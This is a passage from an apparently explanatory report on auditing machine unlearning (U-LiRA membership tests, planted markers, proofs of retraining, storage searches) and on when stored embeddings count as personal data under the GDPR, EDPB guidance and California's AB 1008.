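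Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, therefore build a separate test for each record. Their method, U-LiRA, works as follows for Alice's scan:

1. The auditor draws a dataset that includes the scan, trains a model on it and applies the clinic's unlearning method to the scan.
2. The auditor trains a second model on the same dataset without the scan.
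3. For both models, the auditor notes the probability $p$ that the model gives to the scan's correct label and converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. After many repetitions, the auditor fits one bell curve to the results from the unlearned models and another to those from the retrained models.
5. The auditor computes the same number $o$ for the clinic's real model and checks which curve fits it better.

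If the curves have means $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$, the estimated probability that the model once trained on the scan is

$$p_{\text{member}}=\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu,\sigma^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu,\sigma^2)+\mathcal N(o;\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2)} ,$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of the curve at $o$. For instance, suppose the unlearned models average 3, the retrained ones average 1, and both standard deviations are 1. The clinic's model gives the correct label a probability of 92%, so $o$ is about 2.5. The heights are then in the ratio 0.88 to 0.32, and $p_{\text{member}}$ is 0.73. With perfect unlearning the two curves would coincide, and the result would always be 0.5.

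Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training photos. They separately deleted 40 random sets of 200 images, all of one class, from each classifier, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. For each image, they used 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

Before any unlearning, both U-LiRA and a simpler test with one rule for all images were more than 78% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. After unlearning with the two best methods, the simpler test's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA was generally more accurate. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the simpler tests substantially overstate privacy. Unlearning also made some deleted images easier to detect, and the two best methods increased leakage for over half of the images that were not deleted.

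The conditions favoured the attacks. The classifiers were trained on only 25,000 images, without the random crops and flips that normally reduce memorisation, and reached about 73% accuracy on new images. A model that memorises less would probably reveal less about its training data.

U-LiRA also takes a lot of computation, and the auditor must know the training and unlearning procedures and have similar data on which to repeat them. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) used a version that needs less computation, but it still requires 50 base models and 40 deletions from each. The test is even harder to run on a continual learner, because the auditor would have to repeat every training stage in order, and the clinic may no longer have the data.

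Tests that need less compute can still help in choosing an unlearning method. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) notes that when U-LiRA ranks one method above another, a simple test generally does too. But Alice can't learn from such a ranking whether her own record is still detectable.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains that an evaluator counts a low attack success rate on deleted records as good unlearning, while an attacker wants a high one. An operator that chooses its own test therefore has a reason to choose a weak one.

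A formal guarantee does limit every attack. *Attribute-to-Delete* gives the ceiling: if a method satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, even the best attacker's accuracy is at most

$$\tfrac12 e^{\varepsilon}+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the ceiling on an attack's accuracy is about 55%. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.69, the ceiling passes 100% and no longer limits the attack. By the same formula, an attack that is reliably right 60% of the time disproves any claim that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.18, but a failed attack doesn't prove that $\varepsilon$ is small.

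Tests based on outputs can also miss what the encoder retains. As described earlier, Jeon and colleagues' model passed a membership test after they changed only its final layer.

### How much a negative result tells Alice

Suppose a membership test flags 10% of records that are still in the model and 1% of those that the operator has deleted. Alice starts with even odds that hers is gone, and the test doesn't flag it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is gone becomes

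$$\frac{0.5\times0.99}{0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.90}\approx 0.52 .$$

The test did not flag her record, but that is almost no evidence that it was deleted, because the test usually misses records that are still in the model. A flag would have raised the probability that the deletion had failed to 91%.

Repeating the test would help only if each run gave independent evidence. It would then take 31 negative results to raise the probability to 95%. But if her scan leaves little trace in the model's answers, every run is likely to miss it for the same reason.

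The same weak test is much more useful to a regulator who can check many deletions at once. Out of 1,000 records, it should flag about 10, give or take 3, if the operator deleted them all, and about 100 if the operator deleted none. If 100 of the records remained, it should flag about 19, enough to justify a closer look. The regulator would need to know both of the test's error rates for this particular model.

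The table compares this test with a storage search. For illustration, we assume the search finds 99% of the copies in the files it covers and gives a false match for 0.1% of deleted records. In the last row, one in five retained vectors is somewhere the auditor doesn't search.

| Test | Detects a retained record | Wrongly flags a deleted record | Chance the record is gone after a negative result |
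|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 10% | 1% | 52% |
| Storage search, all locations covered | 99% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Storage search, one copy in five elsewhere | 79% | 0.1% | 83% |

A storage search can thus give Alice assurance, but only to the extent that the list of locations is complete. It doesn't examine the encoder's weights, so it can't replace an auditor's test of the model.

### Probes and planted records

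A linear probe requires access to the encoder, suitable test images and a retrained reference, and it is of little use for checking whether one person's data has been deleted. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that probes scored up to 15.4 percentage points above the reference after whole classes were deleted. When the researchers deleted random individual records instead, probes did no better than chance, at about 50%. An operator could present this result as proof of deletion, but the probe may be unable to detect single records.

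Data owners can check for deletion without access to the model's internals by planting markers in their data, as *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes. Before handing over the data, the owner changes some records so that a model trained on them gives a chosen wrong answer to inputs that contain the marker. After asking for deletion, the owner queries the model with marked examples. If it still gives the wrong answer, the operator has not removed the influence of the marked records.

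Testing a model for planted markers can give clear results. Suppose a model trained on the markers gives the planted answer 80% of the time, and a model not trained on them gives it 10% of the time. The data owner sends ten marked queries and concludes that the data remains if at least five return the planted answer. If the queries are independent, the owner has a 0.2% chance of wrongly accusing an honest operator and a 0.6% chance of missing a model from which the data was never removed.

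Alice could not have used this method. She would have had to plan it before her scan, and one altered scan among thousands would probably not change the model's behaviour. Planting wrong diagnoses in a medical system could also harm other patients. The test covers only the model's answers, so it cannot detect a stored embedding.

An auditor can test the storage more safely with an invented patient. The auditor submits an artificial record that looks ordinary, confirms that its vector is on disk, asks the clinic to delete it, and then searches the disk again. This tests the clinic's normal procedure without involving anyone's real data. It doesn't prove that the clinic followed the same procedure for Alice, and the clinic could treat the record differently if it recognised the test.

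*Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a method in which a trusted third party obtains the model and tries to recover the person's own record from it, so no planted records are needed. The method includes an optional check before deletion, but that check is essential for a meaningful result. If the third party couldn't recover the record before deletion, failing to recover it afterwards is no evidence that it was deleted.

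### Signed logs, proofs and trusted hardware

An operator can also provide evidence about the deletion process. In the key-destruction scheme of Chakraborttii and colleagues, the system computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the user's ID, the numbers of the old and new keys, and the time. The operator signs the hash with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

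A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed those four items. None of them depends on the vector, on the index file or on whether the system destroyed the encryption key. A clinic could sign the same log entry without encrypting anything, or after copying Alice's vector to another disk. The signature therefore records only a claim that the erasure took place, although Chakraborttii and colleagues describe it as auditable proof of erasure. This doesn't settle whether the signature would help the clinic meet its legal burden of proof.

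The clinic could make the log more useful by adding a hash of each storage file after the deletion and having an outside service sign and date the entry. The clinic then couldn't backdate the entry or show an auditor a different file later without detection. But the log still wouldn't cover any file the clinic left out.

A log also conflicts with Garg and colleagues' definition, because an entry about Alice would not exist if she had never contacted the clinic. The same applies to the list of deleted record numbers that stops a restored backup from bringing her data back. The log and the list reveal less if their numbers can no longer be linked to a name, but they still show that deletions took place.

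Proofs of computation cover more than a log does. Zhang and colleagues describe a proof of retraining, in which the operator records each training step: the weights $w_t$ after the step, the batch of data $d_t$ and the update rule $g_t$. A verifier repeats the steps and checks that

$$\|w_t-g_t(w_{t-1},d_t)\|\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_t\cap D_e=\varnothing ,$$

where $\tau$ allows for rounding and $D_e$ is the forget set. The first condition shows that each step follows from the one before, and the second that no batch contains a deleted record. If the clinic had filed Alice's scan twice, the verifier would also have to look for the second copy, because it might have a different record number.

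Repeating every step takes as much computing as retraining did, and the verifier needs all the other patients' scans. Cryptographic proofs called SNARKs let a verifier check a computation without repeating it. Trusted hardware, such as Intel's SGX, instead runs a program in a protected part of the processor and can certify which program it ran. Both methods can reduce the tolerance $\tau$ to zero.

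A continual learner that has discarded its scans can't retrain, so it can't produce such a proof for its encoder. The task is much smaller for a classifier built from sums, because the operator only has to prove one subtraction and the calculation of the new weights.

A proof of deletion is useful only if it covers the model the clinic runs, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the verifier can confirm this. Even with that assumption, they found that a dishonest operator could pass both marker tests and checks of a recorded retraining while keeping information from the deleted data.

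Logs, proofs and protected processors cannot rule out a copy on another machine. Garg and colleagues note that proving deletion to a user is impossible in general, because a malicious operator could have made a secret copy. They therefore write their definition for honest operators who want to check their own systems.

They mention two kinds of exception. One is a limit on the operator's storage. If a device has exactly one gigabyte of memory and can return a fresh gigabyte of random data, it has no room for anything else. The other involves quantum data, which the operator may be unable to copy. Neither applies to a clinic with ordinary computers and cloud storage.

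### An audit in order

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, warn that operators may present only the tests that their system passes. The auditor should therefore choose the tests, the thresholds and the files to inspect before receiving any results. An audit of Alice's deletion could then proceed as follows:

1. **List every location.** The clinic lists its buffers, indexes, write-ahead logs, backups, matrices, key stores and checkpoints, and the auditor compares the list with the machines and storage accounts that the clinic pays for. The list must include temporary models, such as the frozen earlier copy that the method in *Learning with Unlearning* uses for repair.
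2. **Prepare the search before the deletion.** The auditor computes Alice's embedding with every encoder version that processed her record. The auditor then confirms that the search finds it in the places where it should be.
3. **Search the raw files afterwards.** The auditor makes a read-only copy of the storage and checks every vector, including those marked as deleted. The auditor also restores a backup on a separate machine to check that Alice's entry does not come back into use.
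4. **Check the sums.** The differences between the old and new versions should be exactly $f^{\top}f$ for the feature matrix and $f^{\top}y$ for the label sum. The auditor then recalculates the classifier from the new sums. Checking the classifier alone isn't enough, since some deletions leave it unchanged.
5. **Test the encoder.** If the clinic used Alice's scan to train the encoder, the auditor asks for a proof of retraining or a formal guarantee. If the clinic has neither, the auditor can apply U-LiRA to a large batch of deletions, where even a weak test can detect a general failure.
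6. **Repeat the checks later.** The auditor runs them again after the next round of training and after the old backups should have expired. Both the stored files and the model's behaviour can change after a successful first audit.
7. **Delete the audit material.** The auditor destroys Alice's reference embedding, the old sums and the copied files. If the auditor ran U-LiRA on her own scan, that includes more than a hundred models that trained on it.

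Steps 3 and 4 can give strong evidence about the files that the auditor inspected. Step 5 gives a guarantee only if the clinic retrained or used an unlearning method with a proof. Otherwise, one scan could still slightly influence the encoder and other patients' embeddings without any of these tests detecting it.

The audit can't rule out a copy on a machine missing from the list, or one that the clinic has encrypted or rotated with a key it did not disclose. It also can't find a copy that an employee, a supplier or an intruder made before Alice's request.

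## When a stored embedding counts as personal data

The right to erasure covers only personal data. If the vectors in the clinic's buffer are anonymous, Alice has no right to demand their deletion, even if an audit finds them on the disk. Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The format doesn't matter, so a list of 768 numbers can be personal data just as a photo can.

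The main recent guidance on when data stops being personal is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, so the final version may differ. The draft has no section on embeddings, but its general test applies to any data. Data is personal only if it relates to a person and someone could identify that person.

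### When information relates to a person

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Nowak* in 2017 that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. An Irish trainee accountant had failed an exam and asked for his script under data protection law. The Court found that his answers and the examiner's comments both related to him.

A medical record relates to the patient through its content. A car's service record is mainly about the car, but it relates to the mechanic through its purpose if the garage uses it to judge the mechanic's work. The EDPB uses taxi locations as an example of data that relates to a person through its effect. A company may collect them only to plan routes, but they also show when each driver takes a break.

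The vector of Alice's note relates to her through its content because it encodes what the note describes. Nobody can read this directly from the numbers, but the EDPB accepts that a link to a person may appear only after further processing. Inversion and linear probes are examples of such processing.

Alice's scan slightly changed the encoder that produced Bob's embedding, but that influence alone doesn't make the embedding information about her. It relates only to Bob unless someone can learn something about Alice from it or is likely to treat her differently because of it.

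### Who could identify the person

The EDPB takes identifying someone to mean distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. A person is identifiable if someone could do this by means reasonably likely to be used, taking into account the cost, the time, the available technology and any extra information they could obtain. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant, but it doesn't have to be zero.

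The EDPB warns operators against arguing that nobody has a motive to identify anyone, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. A legal ban on identification counts only if it works in practice, and a contractual ban doesn't count as a legal ban.

Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB could match codes to names. The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them, but that coded data can be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify those people.

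The SRB still lost on its duty to tell people who would receive their data. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the comments were personal data for the SRB, whether or not Deloitte could identify the people who wrote them.

The EDPB limits the effect of the SRB judgment in two ways that matter for embeddings. One is that a company processing data on another's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from the other's perspective. If a clinic rents space in a cloud vector database, the vectors are personal data for the database company too, even if its staff could never identify a patient. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, calls this striking because the SRB case concerned data sent to such a processor, although the Court could not take that into account.

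The other limit is that the data becomes indirectly personal for the holder too if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the people in it.

The table applies this test to an operator that has its own encoder. The EDPB does not discuss most of these cases, so the results are not settled law.

| Stored item | Likely status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
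| Embedding with a user ID | Personal | The operator can look up the ID |
| Embedding without an ID | Usually personal | Whether anyone can match it to a known record or reconstruct enough of it |
| Face template | Personal, and specially protected if used for recognition | A new photo is enough to recognise the person |
| Prototype of one person | Personal | It is the person's own embedding, or an average of several |
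| Prototype of thousands of people | Usually anonymous | Whether earlier versions survive |
| Feature matrix | Varies | The number of records, the length of the embeddings and whether earlier versions survive |
| Encoder weights | Disputed | Whether anyone can extract training data |

### Removing the ID

For less obvious cases, the EDPB proposes three criteria. No Record Isolation means the data contains no unique combination of values relating to one person. No Linkage means nobody can match a record to one about the same person in another dataset. No Inference means nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data. Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails any of them, the operator has to examine whether the failure allows someone to identify a person.

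An operator can separately assess each party that might obtain the data, which the EDPB calls the contextual approach. The alternative is the simplified approach, which ignores differences in the parties' access and resources. It is easier and safer, but it may treat data as personal when the law does not.

Almost every embedding fails No Record Isolation, because different records rarely produce the same numbers. Even keeping only the sign of each of 768 entries would allow $2^{768}$ possible patterns. But a unique vector doesn't identify Alice unless someone also connects it to her.

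The clinic can usually link a stored embedding to a patient. If her scan is still in her file, the clinic can run it through the encoder and look for the matching vector, so removing the ID from the buffer achieves little. If the clinic has discarded every copy of the scan, whether it can still make the link depends on what the scan showed. The EDPB considers that records of a physiological state are likely to meet No Linkage if many patients have similar values and the state varies over time. An embedding of a single white blood cell fits that description fairly well. An embedding of a chest X-ray may not, because the shape of a person's ribs changes little between visits.

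Embeddings of text often fail No Inference as well. The inversion attacks described earlier recovered most patients' names from embeddings of hospital notes. The EDPB makes an exception for unreliable attacks, such as when an attacker correctly infers the salary of one employee in a large organisation but can't tell which of the results is right. That exception hardly applies to Vec2Text, because an attacker who can query the encoder can check each reconstruction against the stored vector.

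The clinic must also consider people who are not supposed to have the data, such as the rogue employees and cybercriminals the EDPB lists. The EDPB gives the example of a media company that removes identifying details from data before sharing it but keeps the originals on poorly protected servers. Hackers could take both the originals and the shared data, so the shared data is not anonymous for them. A clinic that keeps its vectors and encoder on the same badly secured machine is in a similar position.

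Suppose the clinic instead gives vectors without IDs to an independent laboratory, which decides for itself how to use them. The vectors may then be anonymous for the laboratory but still personal data for the clinic. They are most likely to be anonymous for the laboratory if the encoder is private and the laboratory can't query it. With a commercial encoder, the laboratory could buy access and run an inversion attack, or hire someone to do it.

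### Face templates and special categories

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of some kinds of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These kinds of data include biometric data that an operator uses to identify a person uniquely.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. An embedding from a face-recognition encoder meets both conditions. An ordinary photo generally doesn't, because recital 51 treats photos as biometric data only when specific technical means make it possible to identify or authenticate a person from them. An operator that deletes its photos but keeps the face embeddings may therefore have replaced ordinary personal data with a specially protected kind,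 though many papers present that exchange as a privacy safeguard.

Deleting the name from a face template doesn't make it anonymous. If a shop's camera recognises the same unnamed face a week later, the shop can treat that customer differently from the others, which the EDPB counts as identification. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, such as letting a phone sort family photos, but not an employer's use of the same software on its staff.

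The purpose of storing an embedding also matters. An operator may store face embeddings only to tell real images from fakes. The biometric rule in Article 9 would probably not apply, even if the embeddings could distinguish individuals, because the operator doesn't use them to identify anyone. The embeddings could still be ordinary personal data, and they could fall under Article 9 for another reason.

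A vector computed from Alice's diagnosis is data about her health, and the law may protect it even if it reveals the diagnosis only indirectly. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, notes that the Court of Justice has extended Article 9 to data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact. Article 9 therefore seems to cover a vector from which a linear probe can predict a diagnosis.

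### Averages and matrices

A prototype, which is an average of several embeddings, can still be one person's data. If it is computed from five photos of Alice, the EDPB would treat the photos as one record because they all show the same person. The prototype summarises that record and contains nothing about anyone else, so it has the same status as a single embedding.

For averages over many people, the EDPB suggests comparing the average computed with Alice's records to the same average computed without them. If someone can draw the same conclusion about her from either average, the conclusion comes from knowledge about people in general and not from her data. A clinic that uses its leukaemia prototype to recognise the disease in a new patient learns something about that patient, but this doesn't make the prototype the patient's personal data.

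If $m$ is the average of $n$ embeddings, $f$ is Alice's embedding and $m'$ is the average without it, then

$$m-m'=\frac{f-m'}{n}.$$

If each embedding has length at most 1, the difference is at most $2/n$, or 0.0004 for 5,000 people. It is hard to see what anyone could learn about Alice from such a small change.

An attacker who already has her embedding could try to find out whether the average includes her. This matters because membership can itself be sensitive. The EDPB gives the example of a dataset about a rowing club, where being in the data reveals that someone is a member. Being in a leukaemia prototype reveals a diagnosis. Suppose that the $d$ entries of an embedding vary independently and that the attacker knows the average for the general population. The attacker can then take the dot product of two differences, Alice's embedding minus the population average and the prototype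 minus the population average. Including her in the prototype raises the result by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

standard deviations. With 768 entries and 5,000 people this is 0.39, too little for a reliable answer. With 50 people it is 3.9, which makes her membership easy to detect. Entries in real embeddings are correlated, which weakens the test, but a prototype of a few dozen people is clearly a doubtful candidate for anonymity.

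A feature matrix holds far more numbers than an average and can reveal membership even when it covers hundreds of people. The earlier test of whether Alice's embedding lies in the space spanned by a group of deleted records also works on a whole matrix if the matrix sums fewer embeddings than each embedding has entries, for example 600 embeddings of 768 entries each. The test stops working once the summed embeddings span all 768 dimensions, or if the operator has added enough noise.

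Even an average over very many embeddings can be personal data if someone has an earlier version of it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000, and an internal report lists the total for five of them, €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The same subtraction recovers Alice's embedding from the averages before and after her deletion. Under the contextual approach, the current average could be anonymous for the public but personal data for a clinic that still has the earlier average in a backup.

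A store may contain both personal and anonymous data. If a class contains only one patient, its column in the classifier's label sums is her embedding. The EDPB would treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless the operator can treat the two kinds differently and does so (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The clinic can set aside one column of the label sums, but it can't separate one patient's data from the rest of the feature matrix because every record contributes to the same numbers.

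### Encoder weights

The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB (2024) answered in Opinion 28/2024 that this depends on the individual model. According to the National Law Review's summary, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not, must be insignificant in both cases. Pinsent Masons' *EDPB opinion spurs need for GDPR AI adaptability, say experts* reports the EDPB's view that data "absorbed" in a model's parameters will often be personal.

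Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that language models store no personal data at all. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) starts from how these models break text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how likely one piece is to follow another in a given context. The Court of Justice had applied the term personal data to items such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers, each of which points to a particular person or their property. The authority argued that neither the word pieces nor the learned relationships between them point to anyone in this way.

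Hamburg also dismissed the evidence from extraction attacks. It argued that a model may produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and that checking whether the statement came from the training data requires access to that data. The attacks also take expertise and money, and some may be illegal, so they might not count as means reasonably likely to be used. On this view, people can demand erasure of a system's inputs and outputs but not of anything in the model. The Danish authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

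The argument about word pieces is weak, because a database can also store a name in fragments, and what matters is whether someone can put them back together. The argument about effort is stronger, but its strength depends on the model and weakens as attacks improve. Pesch points out that researchers have extracted personal data from all the relevant pretrained language models, and that a chatbot user may need only a prompt beginning "Who is". Pesch also reports, from two independent sources, that Hamburg expressly gave up its view at a 2025 court hearing in Cologne on Meta's AI training.

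In Hamburg's paper, "embeddings" means the vectors a language model learns for word pieces, not embeddings of a person's record, so its conclusion doesn't apply to the clinic's buffer. If anything, Hamburg's reasoning suggests the opposite conclusion for the buffer, because each row comes from one patient and describes that patient.

The case for calling the clinic's encoder anonymous is stronger than it is for a chatbot, because the encoder returns vectors instead of sentences and the tests described earlier mostly failed to detect the trace of one scan among thousands. But Pesch argues that the operator has to support a claim of anonymity with evidence, and a failed attack is weak evidence. A clinic that has discarded its scans can't retrain the model without Alice's data, so it can't make the EDPB's comparison of $A(D)$ with $A(D')$. In such cases, the EDPB allows the operator to show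 instead that the same conclusion about Alice would have followed from general knowledge.

Some weights are personal data on either view. In the door-entry system described earlier, each employee's weight vector closely follows their average embedding, and anyone with the class labels can tell whose it is. A checkpoint with one anchor per person raises the same problem.

### The dispute over relative identifiability

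In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court confirmed a relative reading of personal data under the GDPR. Whether data is personal for a given holder depends on the means available to that holder to identify the person. Under an absolute reading, data would be personal for everyone if anyone could identify the person.

Supporters of the relative reading argue that it rewards organisations for removing identifying information. If a hospital's vectors remain personal data even for a laboratory that can't identify any patient, the laboratory gains little legally from receiving them without identifying information. *Context Is Not a Loophole* (2026) warns that organisations would then keep working with identifiable data under heavier and more opaque arrangements, which wouldn't help the people the data describes.

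The main objection to the relative test is that a file's status can change as it moves. A list of vectors may be anonymous for a company without the encoder and become personal data again when someone with the encoder obtains it, yet Alice may have no rights against the company that passed the list on. The test is also easy to get wrong. The EDPB acknowledges that an operator may mistakenly conclude that data is anonymous because it doesn't know what other parties can do.

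In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the relative test into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to Millendorf of the law firm Foley & Lardner, the proposal would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. In substance, whether information is personal for a holder would depend on that holder's own means of identifying the person. It would not be personal for that holder merely because someone else, including a later recipient, could identify the person.

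The Commission's rule on later recipients narrows the definition of personal data further than the EDPB's reading of the case law does. Suppose that a laboratory can't identify anyone from the clinic's vectors but is likely to sell them to the company that made the encoder. The EDPB's draft would treat the vectors as personal data for the laboratory too, whereas under the Commission's wording the likely sale alone would not make them personal data for the laboratory.

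The member states rejected the change. A compromise text from February 2026 had already left it out, IAPP (2026) reported. France and Poland welcomed this in the Council of the EU's collection of government comments, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). France wanted to keep the current definition as interpreted in the Court's latest judgments, so its position doesn't reject *EDPS v SRB*. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said that the Commission's change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The digital rights group EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), welcomed the removal of the change but wanted the whole package rejected.

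Critics on the other side think the Council's text misses a chance for reform. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the text drops three of the Commission's four main changes to the GDPR and that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv also considers the text a step in the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*.

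EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. The position also contains new safeguards that would allow sensitive data to be used for biometric verification, which could affect face templates. An earlier Council document proposed moving the factors for identifiability from the GDPR's recitals into a binding article and asking the EDPB for criteria on when pseudonymisation works.

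Negotiations on the final law cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Two of its committees share responsibility for the proposal. According to *Data Privacy Ranking*, by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Until a new law passes, the existing definition and *EDPS v SRB* apply.

### California's rule on abstract formats

Hamburg's paper drew attention in the United States, where Bloomberg Tax, in *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), described an intensifying debate over what happens to personal data inside language models. The following month, California addressed the question of format by adopting AB 1008, which amended the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act and took effect on 1 January 2025.

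Under the amended definition, personal information can exist in physical formats, digital formats and "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata and AI systems capable of outputting personal information. This list isn't exhaustive, so the definition can cover embeddings without naming them. Whatever its format, the information must still relate to a particular consumer or household, or be reasonably capable of being linked to one. A vector stored with a customer number would qualify, but a vector averaged over thousands of customers normally would not.

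For language models, the Californian wording is close to the EDPB's concern with what queries can reveal, and it is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view. It is less suited to encoders. A face encoder outputs a template for any photo, even one of a person who wasn't in its training data, so the personal information in its output may come entirely from the photo rather than the weights. AB 1008 doesn't distinguish between these two sources.

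The California Consumer Privacy Act matters more for a photo service or a shop than for Alice's clinic, because it exempts medical information that federal or state health privacy laws cover.

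## What the duty to erase requires of an operator

Suppose the embedding in the clinic's buffer is Alice's personal data. She can have it erased if one of the six grounds in Article 17 of the GDPR applies:

1. The clinic no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used it.
2. Alice withdraws the consent that the clinic relied on, and it has no other legal basis.
3. She successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
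4. The clinic processed the data unlawfully.
5. EU or national law obliges the clinic to erase the data.
6. An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The clinic may refuse if it needs the data for one of five purposes: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics; or legal claims. The research exception applies only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and that is hard to argue when the data is one vector among thousands.

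Each exception covers only the processing that its purpose requires. National law may require the clinic to keep Alice's scan in her medical file for years, but that duty doesn't justify keeping an embedding of the scan in a replay buffer. The clinic may therefore have to delete the embedding even while it keeps the scan.

The clinic must erase Alice's data "without undue delay" and tell her within one month what it has done. If requests are complex or numerous, it can take up to two more months, if it tells her about the extension within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to the authority or go to court.

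Under Article 19, the clinic must also notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This probably includes the independent laboratory, although the laboratory could argue that it never received personal data, because its vectors came without IDs and it can't identify any patient. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court judged the duty to name recipients from the position of the organisation that collected the data, and the same reasoning would probably apply here. The clinic can easily avoid the dispute by sending the laboratory the row number to delete.

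### The duty to show compliance

Articles 5 and 24 of the GDPR require the clinic to demonstrate that it complies. Fines for violating people's rights can reach €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The EDPB's Guidelines 5/2019 explain when a person can have a search engine remove a result from searches for their name. The EDPB has since noted that their discussion of the grounds and exceptions may be relevant "to a certain extent" to other organisations. That doesn't make the guidelines a technical standard for deletion, though some technical papers cite them as requiring "verifiable" erasure.

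The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't prescribe a method. Operators are bound by the general duty of accountability, but they can choose how to meet it, for example with the storage searches and checks of sums described earlier.

### Vectors without names

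Many continual learners store embeddings without recording whose they are. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that doesn't need to identify people for its purposes doesn't have to keep or collect extra information just to answer requests. If the clinic can show that it can't identify Alice in its buffer, it must tell her so where possible, and her right to erasure then lapses unless she provides information that lets the clinic identify her.

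Alice can provide that information by bringing her scan, which the clinic can use to find the matching row. If her scan is still in her medical file, the clinic doesn't need her help and can't rely on Article 11.

Article 11 creates an awkward incentive to remove IDs from the buffer, which protects patients if someone steals it but makes their erasure requests harder to fulfil. A clinic could reduce the conflict by giving each patient a random receipt number and storing their embedding under it, without keeping a list of who received which number. Alice could then have her row deleted by presenting her number.

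The exemption suspends only the rights in Articles 15 to 20. The clinic must still follow the GDPR's basic principles, including the rule against keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary, so it needs to set a retention period for the buffer even if the buffer contains no names.

### What 32 authorities found in practice

In 2025, thirty-two data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests. The EDPB announced in February 2026 that nine of them had opened or continued formal investigations, while the other 23 had only gathered facts. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 answers. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average.

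That rating may be too generous. The EDPB lists missing procedures and fear of an investigation among the possible reasons for the low response, so organisations with poor practices may have been less likely to answer. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in two years, so their procedures were largely untested.

Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasure requests that affected backups, and many excluded backups from erasure by default without giving a reason. Some waited until a newer backup overwrote the old one. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable, because its purpose is to preserve intact data after an attack or failure. In that case, the organisation should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores, as far as possible.

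The EDPB doesn't say how long data may stay in a backup after an erasure request, though it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. One authority found that some organisations delete backup data in stages over such long periods that it was hard to tell whether they met this requirement. One good practice the EDPB mentions is replacing the personal data in a backup with random characters. For an embedding, this would mean overwriting its 768 numbers with random ones.

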